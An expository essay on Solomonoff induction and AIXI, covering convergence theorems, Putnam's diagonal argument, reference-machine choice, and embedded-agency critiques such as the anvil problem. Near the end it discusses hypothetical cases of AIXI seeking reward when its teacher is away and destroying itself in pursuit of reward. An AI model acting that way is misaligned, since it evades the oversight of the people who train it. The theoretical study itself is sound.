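On the small machine, the hypothesis "always 0" has prior 1/8, so the mixture's regret against it is at most 3 bits. After eight 0s, the mixture's loss is log₂(1024/129), or about 2.99 bits, and the loss of "always 0" is zero. If the output is 01101000 instead, it rules out every hypothesis except the fair coin. The fair coin's loss is 8 bits and the mixture's is 10, so the regret is 2 bits, the maximum for a prior of 1/4.

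With a short list of experts, as in MIRI's example, the bound is only as useful as the best expert on the list. M's list includes every computable forecaster. A forecaster with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can't beat M by more than 100 bits in total on any sequence, even one that no program could have generated. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey the close connection between this kind of prediction and data compression, which Bédard's horse race illustrated. In compression, the regret is the number of extra bits in the compressed file, and 100 extra bits would hardly matter for a recording of a billion bits.

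If the data follow a fixed computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, the same inequality limits M's errors directly. Let pₙ be the probability M gives to the correct nth digit. The error 1 − pₙ is at most ln(1/pₙ), and domination limits the sum of these logarithms, which is −ln M(x). So if a k-bit program prints the sequence, the errors sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*.

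They also apply M to the old puzzle of how probable it is that the sun will always rise, given that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's rule of succession gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to another sunrise after n of them. That soon gets close to 1, but the product over all future days is zero, so under this rule the sun is certain to fail to rise eventually. If we write each sunrise as a 0, M's probability for a row of n 0s can only fall as n grows, but it can't fall below the weight of a program that prints 0 for ever. It therefore levels off at some positive value, and after enough sunrises M gives a probability close to 1 that they will never stop. On the small machine, that probability reaches 99.2 per cent after eight 0s.

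### The convergence theorem

Most data contain some noise, and even a perfect forecaster of a noisy source would be uncertain about the next digit. For such a source, M does well if its probabilities come close to the true ones, and Solomonoff proved in 1978 that they do.

Let μ be the true source, a probability distribution that a program of k bits can calculate. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square this difference. The theorem is that

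E [ sum over all steps of (M's probability of 1 − μ's probability of 1)² ] ≤ (k ln 2)/2 + c

E is the average over the sequences the source might produce, each weighted by its probability under the source. The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on the source or the length of the data.

The proof starts from the regret bound. M dominates μ with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so its total regret against μ is at most about k bits, or k ln 2 in natural logarithms. The same limit holds for the average regret over the source's sequences. At each step, the expected regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. The expected sum of the squared differences is therefore at most (k ln 2)/2, apart from an additive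 constant.

If 100 bits are enough to describe the source, the expected total squared error is at most about 35, even if the data never end. A step at which M's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average there can be at most about 3,500 such steps. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 350,000 steps. These limits are large compared with a short record, but the output of a camera that delivers a million bits a second exceeds both in the first second. Including the constant c would raise both limits.

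The theorem limits the number of large errors but not when they occur. Solomonoff inferred in 2008 that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen. Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected error falls smoothly. A source that prints a trillion 0s and then only 1s shows why this condition matters. For most of the run of 0s, M assigns an ever higher probability to another 0, because the program that prints 0 forever is shorter than the one that also stores the position of the change. When the first 1 arrives, M still gives 0 a probability near 1, so the error is large. The bound allows this error because storing the position makes the source's description longer and k larger.

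Solomonoff discusses a more realistic version, in which a learning system answers algebra questions until it makes hardly any errors and then suddenly has to answer linguistics questions. Its errors will rise again, which is consistent with the convergence theorem because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra.

The bound is better than the usual results in statistics, where the total error grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations. Solomonoff attributes the difference to the hypotheses. A statistician estimating a coin's bias normally lets it be any real number, which may take infinitely many digits to write down. If the bias is exactly 1/3, a short program can specify it, leaving no parameter to estimate.

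Because the theorem covers every computable source, it also covers sequences that are partly regular and partly random. In Gács and Vitányi's example, every second digit comes from π and the digits between are random. M's forecasts approach certainty on the digits of π and 1/2 on the rest, although M is given no information that there are two kinds of digit. This guarantee applies only if the whole sequence comes from a computable source. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that total error on the regular digits can be infinite if the other digits do not come from such a source.

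The theorem holds for both M and Solomonoff's rescaled version. Peter Gács proved it for M without rescaling, and Solomonoff notes that the limit on the errors is larger in that case.

### Accurate forecasts without a single true program

Solomonoff thought this result explained how a reasoner can come to have an accurate model of the world. He called M *complete*, meaning that it will find any describable regularity "using a relatively small sample of the data". He compared this to astronomy, where Kepler's laws compressed Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions. A program that stores every position gets longer with each night's observations, while one that contains the laws and the starting positions needs only a few more bits to correct for measurement errors. Once the second program is a thousand bits shorter, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the first, and nobody had to suggest ellipses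 in advance. Similarly, Jaynes would not have had to think of the mirror in Mrs Stewart's case, because every computable account of how someone might have faked the scores already has some weight.

But the theorem concerns only forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee finding a regularity, and it can't distinguish between two programs that always make the same forecasts. One program might calculate π by adding up a series, and another by measuring polygons with more and more sides. If the polygon program is 20 bits longer, its weight will always be about a millionth of the other's, even if it actually produced the data.

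The same M can be written as a mixture of different sets of hypotheses. On the small machine, the fair coin has a weight of 1/4. It can be replaced by two hypotheses of weight 1/8 each, one in which the first digit is 0 and one in which it is 1, with fair tosses after that in both. Every forecast stays the same, but the fair coin is no longer on the list. Sterkenburg describes a general theorem of this kind, in which the same class of universal semimeasures results from fair tosses, from many other random inputs, and from mixtures with any suitable weights. So a statement such as "the true program now has 99 per cent of the posterior" depends on the choice of mixture as well as on M and the data.

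In a 1997 abstract, Solomonoff wrote that the only argument that matters for using his method is how well it estimates the probabilities of future events, and that its agreement with people's intuitions about induction is a side issue.

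## Whether the universal prior is universal, and what it says about real learners, 1963 to 2026

The universal prior M learns every computable pattern, but no computer can calculate M. No other design could avoid this limitation, because no predictor that a computer can run will learn every pattern a computer can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's two-part paper appeared.

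Putnam was attacking Carnap's attempt to base induction on logic, which had also inspired Solomonoff. Putnam argued that if Carnap was right, someone could in principle build a "universal learning machine" that always made the prediction the best possible scientist would make. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reduces the dispute to two conditions on such a machine. It should learn every computable sequence, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct next digit eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there. It should also be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it.

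### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any computable predictor p and an opponent who has a copy of its program. Before each digit, the opponent works out the probability that p gives to a 1, and then writes a digit that p considers no more than half likely:

next digit = 1 if p(1 | digits so far) < 1/2, and 0 otherwise

p never gives the digit that comes next a probability above 1/2, however long the sequence runs. Yet the sequence is computable, since a program can generate each digit by running p and comparing the probability it gives with 1/2. So p fails to learn at least one computable sequence.

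Laplace's rule, from the sunrise puzzle, is a good example of a predictor that can be made to fail. It sets the probability that the next digit is 1 at (1s so far + 1) / (digits so far + 2).

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Opponent writes | Probability of that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

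The opponent writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every digit, while a program that predicts this pattern loses nothing, so the rule's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

Adding "alternate" to the predictor's hypotheses fixes this failure. But the enlarged predictor is also computable, so another opponent can generate a sequence that it predicts badly, and the same is true after every further fix. These sequences are not especially complicated, because the opponent's program is only a few lines longer than the predictor's.

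Putnam had imagined a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He wanted a machine to learn only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. A computable predictor can learn all laws of that kind, so his reply is consistent, but the resulting machine is far from universal.

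Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they invent theories. His method keeps a list of theories as people propose them, and always predicts with the first one that fits the data. It will find the true theory if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that the comparison is unfair, because Putnam's method is a framework that someone must still supply with theories. Once a program supplies them, the whole method is computable, and the argument applies to it as it does to any other computable method. A Bayesian who also received new hypotheses as people proposed them would do as well as Putnam's scientist.

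### The escape that gives up computability

Solomonoff worked independently of Putnam, and his theory meets the first condition by giving up the second. Levin's framework made this seem a small loss, because M belongs to the class of semimeasures that it dominates.

A simpler case shows how that is possible. Suppose a program could list all the programs that return a whole number for every whole-number input: f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The rule g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would then define another such program that differs from every program on the list, so no program can produce the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs. Where fᵢ(i) has no value, g(i) has none either, so g can be on the list. Levin's semimeasures, which may stop producing output, correspond to these programs that may never return a number.

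Sterkenburg holds that this escape fails as soon as M is used to forecast. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but the forecast for a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates of both numbers rise. He proves that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by writing 1s until its estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. The estimate must pass 1/2 each time, because M's forecast for a 1 would converge to 1 if the rest of the sequence were all 1s. The sequence is therefore computable, yet M's forecast for the wrong digit exceeds 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

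The remaining option is *limit computability*, which means that a program's estimates of the forecast eventually settle on the right value, but the next estimate may be worse than the last. Anyone who uses the forecast has to stop the program at some point. If they follow a computable rule for when to stop, the rule and the program together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody has a usable method. Admitting all limit-computable predictors as rivals doesn't help either, because an opponent who could also tell which programs halt would defeat any of them.

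This rules out a universal *method* of prediction, though the theorems about M remain true. Sterkenburg asks why, if incomputable predictors are acceptable, we shouldn't use the other mixture in Solomonoff's 1964 paper, which contains only ordinary computable distributions. That mixture also learns every computable source, and its forecasts add up to 1.

### Which reference machine?

Changing the reference machine changes M by at most a constant factor, a result known as the *invariance theorem*. If machine V can simulate machine U after reading c extra bits, a reasoner who uses V loses at most c more bits on any sequence than one who uses U.

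The size of c depends on the pair of machines. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet observed it. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the next one will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. "Green" seems simpler only to people whose language has a basic word for green.

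The same difficulty arises with computers. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever". Neth calls a machine on which the second program is shorter "gruesome". Suppose the first program is 20 bits shorter on the ordinary machine, and the second is 20 bits shorter on the gruesome one. After ten 0s, if these are the only two hypotheses, a reasoner using the ordinary machine gives odds of a million to one on another 0, and a reasoner using the gruesome machine gives the same odds on a 1. If a 0 comes, the second reasoner loses 20 bits. It may then favour a program that predicts the change one digit later, and lose another 20. If the gruesome machine needs 1,000 bits to simulate the ordinary one, the invariance theorem allows about fifty such losses. Fifty losses are negligible over a billion digits, but far too many for someone who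 has seen only ten emeralds.

Sterkenburg points out that how reassuring the invariance theorem is depends on whether the machines or the data are chosen first. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference between their description lengths, divided by the number of digits, shrinks to zero as the data grow. But if the machines are chosen after the data, the difference can be any size, because for every string some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program.

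Several people have looked for a natural machine that would settle the matter. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily the others simulate them. He imagined jumping at random between machines, with a jump more probable when the translator was shorter, and asked how often each machine would come up in the long run. This process has no stable long-run distribution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some agreed standard, but then someone has to choose the standard.

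One could also average over all the machines, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does to describe training, in which a learner sees a dataset of separate sequences before predicting a new one. The reasoner starts with a weight on every universal machine and updates the weights on the dataset, so a machine on which the data have short programs gains weight. The reasoner's total extra error, compared with the process that generated the data, stays below a limit set by that process's initial weight, so the average extra error per sequence falls to zero as the dataset grows. Young also proves that any such average is itself a Solomonoff prior for some single machine. Averaging doesn't remove the arbitrary choice of machine, since the initial weights are arbitrary in the same way. But it makes the choice look less mysterious, because a reference machine can hold the results of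 earlier learning. For example, a reasoner that has seen many emeralds has grounds for using a machine on which "green" is short.

Even a very short translator does not protect an agent that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct reference machines that make AIXI, an agent that chooses its actions by the rewards it expects, perform badly. For any computable policy, however foolish, they describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call hell. They then build a universal prior under which the agent starts out about 99 per cent sure that it lives in such a world. Its confidence never falls while it follows the policy, because it observes exactly what it would in a normal world. It expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward from deviating,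 so it keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 1 per cent.

Leike and Hutter calculate that this "dogmatic" machine needs only about seven extra bits to simulate the normal one. Using it would make little difference to a reasoner who only predicts, but an agent may never recover, because it never takes the action that would expose the mistake. In one of their examples, the agent earns a point for each digit it guesses correctly, and the policy gets every third digit right. AIXI then does worse than random guessing.

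Their other machine makes every action look equally good. It reads a random string as long as the agent's lifetime and uses it to scramble each of the agent's actions differently. All scramblings are equally probable, so the agent's choice has no effect on what it expects to happen. This construction is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because every program on the machine must be longer than the agent's lifetime.

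Neth argues that the standard defence of M combines two replies that don't fit together. Its defenders answer the complaint about reference machines by saying that priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, and they answer the complaint about computability by saying that computers can approximate M. But the approximations need not come to agree. Putnam's argument shows that each one fails to learn some sequence, which another approximation may learn easily.

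For example, if the digits keep alternating, the mixture that adds "alternate" comes to assign a probability near 1 to endless alternation, while Laplace's rule assigns it probability zero after any amount of data. The two start from different assumptions and end up disagreeing as much as possible on the same evidence. A defender could say that M contains their real opinions and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a brain or computer, which can only carry out computable steps, could have M as its opinion.

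### Deriving Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations. M includes this preference by definition, because it gives shorter programs more weight, so it is circular to conclude from M that simple hypotheses are more probable. A non-circular argument would have to show that the preference leads to good predictions, and the convergence theorem appears to do that.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, concludes that this justification does not work. He explains in his later chapter that M succeeds because it dominates every hypothesis, which requires only that each have some weight. If we reverse the weights of the thousand shortest programs for forecasters, so that the longest of them gets the most, the new mixture still learns every computable source. Its loss changes by only a few bits, rising on some sources and falling on others. Nothing in the theorem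 favours the original order, and Sterkenburg writes that "it is not clear what Occam's razor adds".

Rathmanner and Hutter connect the weights with the principle of indifference, the symmetry rule Jaynes's robot used to give a black ball probability 3/10. If all input strings of the same length are equally probable, short programs get more weight because more inputs begin with them, so there is no need for a separate assumption that the world is simple. This answers the charge as far as the formula goes. But the symmetry is between the input strings of a single machine, and it holds for the gruesome machine too, so it gives no reason to prefer another machine. Sterkenburg adds that feeding suitable machines with a loaded coin produces the same class of priors as using a fair one, although program length alone no longer determines the weights.

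Some preference for shorter programs is unavoidable. Weights that add up to 1 can't all be equal across infinitely many programs, and at most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more. Since there are only finitely many programs of each length, the weights must tend towards zero as programs get longer. But they can fall quickly or slowly, and any one long program can still have the largest weight.

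Theorems about prediction can't support Occam's razor when two hypotheses always make the same forecasts. Any argument that uses description length to choose between them needs a separate reason to prefer the shorter one.

### Worlds that no program generates

The convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a computable source. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Physicists have not shown that every process in nature is computable, and it is hard to see how they could. Any record anyone will ever have is finite, so some program can print it.

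Sterkenburg describes a reply that makes no assumption about nature. The regret bound holds on every sequence, including those that no program generates. In a world without computable patterns, M may predict badly, but every computable forecaster will do about as badly or worse. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended induction in a similar way. He could not show that it would succeed, so he tried to show that it would succeed if any method did.

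The reply's bound covers only the total loss, so M can keep making errors on some digits as long as it gains as much on others. This is why the infinite error on regular digits that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found doesn't violate the bound. For arbitrary sequences, M's probabilities can fail to converge to the right answers even when some computable forecaster's do.

The case for ignoring incomputable forecasters was that nobody can use them, but M is incomputable too, so the same argument rules it out. Sterkenburg takes this to defeat the claim that M is the best possible method. The bound is still useful because it shows how well an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do, whatever the world is like.

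### From the ideal to learners that people can build

Solomonoff hoped that his theory would be a "gold standard" that real systems could approach as computers became faster. Sterkenburg gives two reasons to doubt this. First, *every* computable predictor approximates M, because for any program one can design a universal machine that runs that program first, and set the time limit so that it runs nothing else. Calling a neural network an approximation to M therefore doesn't distinguish it from a bad predictor. Second, approximations lose the guarantee that made M attractive, and the theory doesn't explain which ones work better in the time available.

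One of Sterkenburg's examples is *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard file-compression method, came up far more often than complicated ones. Sterkenburg finds this interesting as a fact about the assumptions of one kind of network. He sees no gain in adding that these assumptions resemble *the* universal prior, and would rather know which data the assumptions suit.

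Research on bounded learners has gone furthest where it replaces M's unlimited computing time with a limit. Goldberg and colleagues survey work on whether a given string can be printed within t steps by a program of at most s bits. This question is computable, because a computer can run every program of up to s bits for t steps. But the search can still be very long, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. Whether a much faster procedure exists is an open problem closely tied to the security of encryption.

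A cipher shows how far a fast learner might fall short of M. It can stretch a secret key of 128 bits into a billion digits that look random. A program containing the cipher and the key might be only a few thousand bits long. According to a theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), M makes no more wrong guesses on such a sequence than the sequence's description length, so it would make at most a few thousand mistakes in the billion digits. If the cipher is secure, no fast program without the key can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, even after seeing millions of digits, because the short program is too hard to find.

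Conversely, in many of the results that Goldberg and colleagues survey, a fast test that separates structured strings from random ones is enough to build a learner, even though producing a model seems harder than answering yes or no about whether a short program exists. In some settings, efficient learning is possible exactly when efficient tests of this kind are. Sterkenburg finds this sort of guidance missing from the unbounded theory.

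Limits on time don't remove the problem of unknown constants, however. A theorem in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* resembles the invariance theorem, with running time in place of program length. Any two universal search systems differ in speed by at most a constant factor, which is the same for all tasks. If that factor is a trillion, a search that takes one system a second could take the other more than thirty thousand years.

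Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect M to the models that statisticians and engineers use, which have adjustable parameters such as the weights of a neural network. A Bayesian with such a model averages the forecasts from all parameter settings. This average is an integral over a continuous space, while M is a sum over separate programs. To relate the two, Troiani and Murfet construct a single machine that runs on coin tosses. It starts with the whole parameter space and repeatedly picks a smaller cell at random, in proportion to the prior. By outcome t, the cell is so small that the logarithm of the outcome's probability at its centre differs by at most 1/t² from the value at any other point in the cell. The machine then draws an outcome from the model at that centre. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so for data of any length the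 machine's probability stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian average.

This machine is one of those that M imitates, so domination gives a bound. For n independent outcomes from a fixed source, under some technical conditions,

−ln M(data) ≤ (loss of the best parameter setting) + λ ln n + smaller terms

The number λ is the *learning coefficient*, which measures how much of the parameter space gives nearly the best forecasts. In simple models it is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, many settings can produce the same behaviour, and λ can be much smaller. With a million parameters and a million outcomes, the term λ ln n is about ten million bits if λ is 500,000, but only about 20,000 bits if λ is 1,000. A model with many parameters can therefore be simple in a sense relevant to M.

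But the inequality shows only that M does about as well as the Bayesian learner or better, which is true of M and any computable predictor. The Bayesian learner doesn't always come close to M. If a short program can compute the best parameter setting exactly, as with a coin whose bias is 1/3, M's extra loss stops growing, while the Bayesian learner's keeps growing with ln n. Sterkenburg's objection to treating real learners as approximations of M therefore stands, although λ may help explain why large networks learn.

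In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues instead start with what an agent can do and ask what it must have learned. They consider agents that can reach many goals, including goals with several steps, almost as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who knows such an agent's policy and goals can extract from them a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The better the agent performs, or the more steps its goals can have, the more accurate this model must be.

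An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities it acts on. For example, a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and an agent will pull it a hundred times. Before starting, the agent must commit to one of two goals, that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. A competent agent picks the first goal when k is 50 and the second when k is 90. If it switches when k is about 70, an observer can infer that its behaviour reflects a probability of about 0.7. With ten thousand pulls, the proportion of openings varies much less by chance, so even a small error about the lever would lead to bad choices.

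This result doesn't require a universal prior or a preference for short programs, and it applies to any agent that is good enough, however it learned. Its main restriction is that the agent must see the complete state of its environment at every step. This fits a chess player better than Emmy, the robot who sees her world through a camera. The extracted model also gives only the probability of each next state, so it may not include the underlying laws.

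Lewandowski and colleagues study learners in Emmy's position, as programs running inside a larger computation such as the Game of Life. Solomonoff's reasoner has unlimited memory, and its prediction errors eventually shrink towards zero. An embedded learner always has less capacity than its world, so it may do better to keep adjusting a rough model than to settle on a final one. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure of this continual adjustment called *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex in itself but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent seeking interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning. The second result depends heavily on the choice of goal, since a thermostat can do its job without learning.

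Description length can't be computed, so the experiments used prediction errors instead, measuring how much an agent's errors fell because it kept learning. The usual deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this reduction. Linear networks, which can represent far fewer functions, did better, and improved further as they grew.

Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment as the reference machine, so they measure a program's length in the language of the world's physics. This gives a principled answer to the question Müller could not resolve. But only someone who already knows the physics can use this answer, and an agent inside the world has to choose its prior before learning the physics.

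## AIXI and the agent that leaves itself out of its model, 2000 to 2018

Solomonoff's reasoner only predicts. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended the method to AIXI, an agent that also acts.

Hutter describes the agent and its environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each percept contains an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Each machine also has a private tape for its computations, which the other can neither read nor change.

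The agent wants the highest total reward over a lifetime of m steps. If it knew the environment's program, it could search through all possible courses of action for the best one. Since it doesn't, it gives every possible program q Solomonoff's weight, 2^(−|q|). Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of action at step k in one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−|q|)

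The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that return exactly the percepts o_1r_1 to o_mr_m when the reference machine U runs them on the actions a_1 to a_m, so programs that contradict the percepts so far are excluded. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end. To its left, each Σ averages over the possible next percepts, and each max picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing again. "Arg max" returns the best action, not its value.

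For example, suppose an agent can pull a lever two more times, and only two programs fit its experience. Under program A, which is two bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under program B, which is three bits long, the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 3. A has twice the weight of B, so the agent gives it a probability of 2/3. On the next pull, either lever gives 1 on average, but pulling the right lever also reveals which program is running. If it gives 3, the agent pulls it again and ends with 6. If it gives 0, the agent switches to the left lever and ends with 1. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 6, or about 2.67. Starting with the left lever gives an average of only 2, so AIXI explores by pulling the right one, even though its formula has no separate term for curiosity.

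### Where the agent drops out

In the last sum, the actions are inputs to the program q, so q does not have to model where they come from. Hutter notes that this prior is a probability distribution over percepts, not actions. When he extends Solomonoff's proofs to AIXI, he calls the actions "pure spectators".

If e stands for a percept, the full probability of a history with two actions and two percepts would be

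P(a_1) × P(e_1 | a_1) × P(a_2 | a_1e_1) × P(e_2 | a_1e_1a_2)

AIXI's hypotheses supply only the second and fourth factors. Suppose one hypothesis includes the computer that runs AIXI and correctly predicts a thousand of its yes-or-no choices. Solomonoff induction would favor that hypothesis by a thousand bits over one that guessed, but AIXI gives it no credit because AIXI doesn't use its hypotheses to predict its own actions. Showing AIXI its robot arm through a camera doesn't change this much. Any program can predict that the arm will move once it has received the action "move the arm", so also modeling the computer behind the arm gives a program no advantage.

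AIXI is also harder to compute than anything it considers. Its actions are only limit-computable, which means a program can revise its guess until it reaches the right action, but no program can determine when that has happened. Since AIXI's hypotheses are programs, none can contain a working AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

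Limiting the agent's computing power makes it computable but doesn't add the agent to its own list of hypotheses. Hutter designed a limited version called AIXItl, which runs all programs of up to l bits for up to t steps in each cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl uses only programs proven never to overestimate, and follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes roughly 2^l × t steps per cycle. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that a reasoner that considers only worlds that run for at most t steps per turn must assign probability zero to its own existence. The reasoner itself runs for more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it does too. If l is 50 and t is a million, the reasoner needs about 10²¹ steps per turn, a quadrillion times as many as it allows any world.

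Leaving the agent out lets AIXI learn to predict the rest of the world, provided that world is computable once the actions are given, even though no computable process produces those actions. An approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man and noughts and crosses this way without being told the rules. The approach can fail when something in the world affects the agent's calculations, or depends on them, other than through the two tapes.

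### The anvil

In 2013 and 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Rob Bensinger argued that AIXI is the wrong ideal for any agent with a physical body, because it leaves itself out of its model. In their best-known example, engineers build AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. It has never observed what happens when an anvil lands on the computer that runs it, so it drops one on itself to find out. A person knows that a crushed brain stops thinking, but AIXI's hypotheses are about which percepts follow which actions, so it considers what it will see and what rewards it will get after the anvil has landed.

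The universal prior already includes programs that stop producing percepts, which is why it is only a semimeasure. But AIXI can't gather direct evidence for such a program, because an agent that is still receiving percepts has never seen them end. Two programs might be identical except that one stops producing percepts when the anvil falls. Until then they make the same predictions, so only the prior separates them. If the rule for stopping takes an extra 20 bits, the program that stops remains about a millionth as probable as the other.

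People have never observed their own deaths either, but they have seen or heard of other people dying, and they count themselves as members of the same group. AIXI could watch a thousand computers stop working when anvils fell on them and correctly predict that the next one would stop too. But even if that computer were the one running AIXI, none of AIXI's hypotheses would identify it as the source of AIXI's actions.

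The same criticism applies to changes short of death. People can predict how a drug or injury will affect their thinking from what it did to others. An agent that doesn't model its own thinking as a physical process has no similar way to predict how damage will affect its reasoning, or that a faster processor would improve it.

### What AIXI could still learn

One reply is that AIXI's sensors and limbs belong to its environment even when its brain does not. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that AIXI can therefore predict that an anvil will smash its sensors and limbs, leaving it with no information, no reward and no way to act. If its brain were unbreakable, this prediction would be enough for AIXI to avoid anvils. The reply fails when heat, a magnetic field or a hacker reaches the brain. Orseau and Mark Ring also studied environments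 that can rewrite an agent's memory, and found that the agent would generally have difficulty noticing the changes.

Pain could teach AIXI to be careful. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its reward depends on its battery level, the condition of its body and the approval of a teacher, without whom it would soon run out of power. The robot would lose some reward from small knocks long before it encountered an anvil. The rule that harder knocks reduce reward more is short, fits this experience and also covers the anvil. The robot wouldn't need to understand death. Toddlers don't need to either, and they survive largely because adults watch them. According to Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the problem with him, Hutter adds that for much of history people believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine.

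Bensinger had anticipated this reply. AIXI might notice that punishments come only when the teacher is near the button, and go to the edge of a cliff when the teacher is away. It might also suspect a large reward at the bottom. Hutter expects that an AIXI raised to believe in maximal reward forever after death would probably kill itself, while one raised to expect minimal reward would not. No percept could correct either belief before the agent died. So training can probably make AIXI cautious, but that caution depends on the experiences its teachers arrange.

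In 2024 Wyeth gave a more technical reply, about what AIXI can learn when something else overrides its choice of action. Suppose engineers attach electrodes to the machine, and a current moves the robot's arm left when AIXI had chosen right. Under the standard formula, AIXI takes "left" as a given action and continues from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its own brain from the electrodes.

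Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions. It works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each step, and gives those choices to its hypotheses. The hypotheses must then explain why the arm went left after the agent chose "right", and a short explanation is that currents in the machine affect the arm. Wyeth proves that if a computable rule alters this agent's actions, the probabilities of its percepts are the same as for an ordinary AIXI whose environment includes that rule. After a few harmless experiments, Wyeth's agent could infer that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions, and perhaps leave it with no reward forever.

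Even this variant treats the machine as something that can get between its choices and its arm, not as the source of those choices. The reply also assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices correctly, which a physical machine could do only approximately.

Together, these replies seriously weaken the anvil example as a prediction of AIXI's behaviour. A well-trained AIXI might never touch an anvil, but the criticism of its model still holds. None of AIXI's hypotheses represents its own calculation as a physical event, so it can detect a change to that calculation only through its percepts, including those that show the effects of its actions. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove which of the commonly alleged failures occur, focusing on Joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its actions as well as its percepts.

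Soares illustrates the remaining problem with the Heating Up game, in which the agent doesn't die. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize easily, or take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires an extremely long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that finds the solution efficiently wins ten prizes, while one that finds the same solution by brute force may overheat and win nothing. The programs on AIXI's list receive only the action, which is identical in both cases, so they can't represent the difference in how the agent computed it. After several failures, AIXI could learn that trying to crack the box wins nothing, but it could not work out that a calculation producing less heat might succeed.

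### A definition with the agent inside the world

*Failures of an Embodied AIXI* suggests that connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, so that it can rewrite itself, is a simple repair but unlikely to work. The agent would be AIXItl for one step, during which it would wrongly assume that its output couldn't change its code. Without a good model of self-modification, it would very probably replace itself with something useless.

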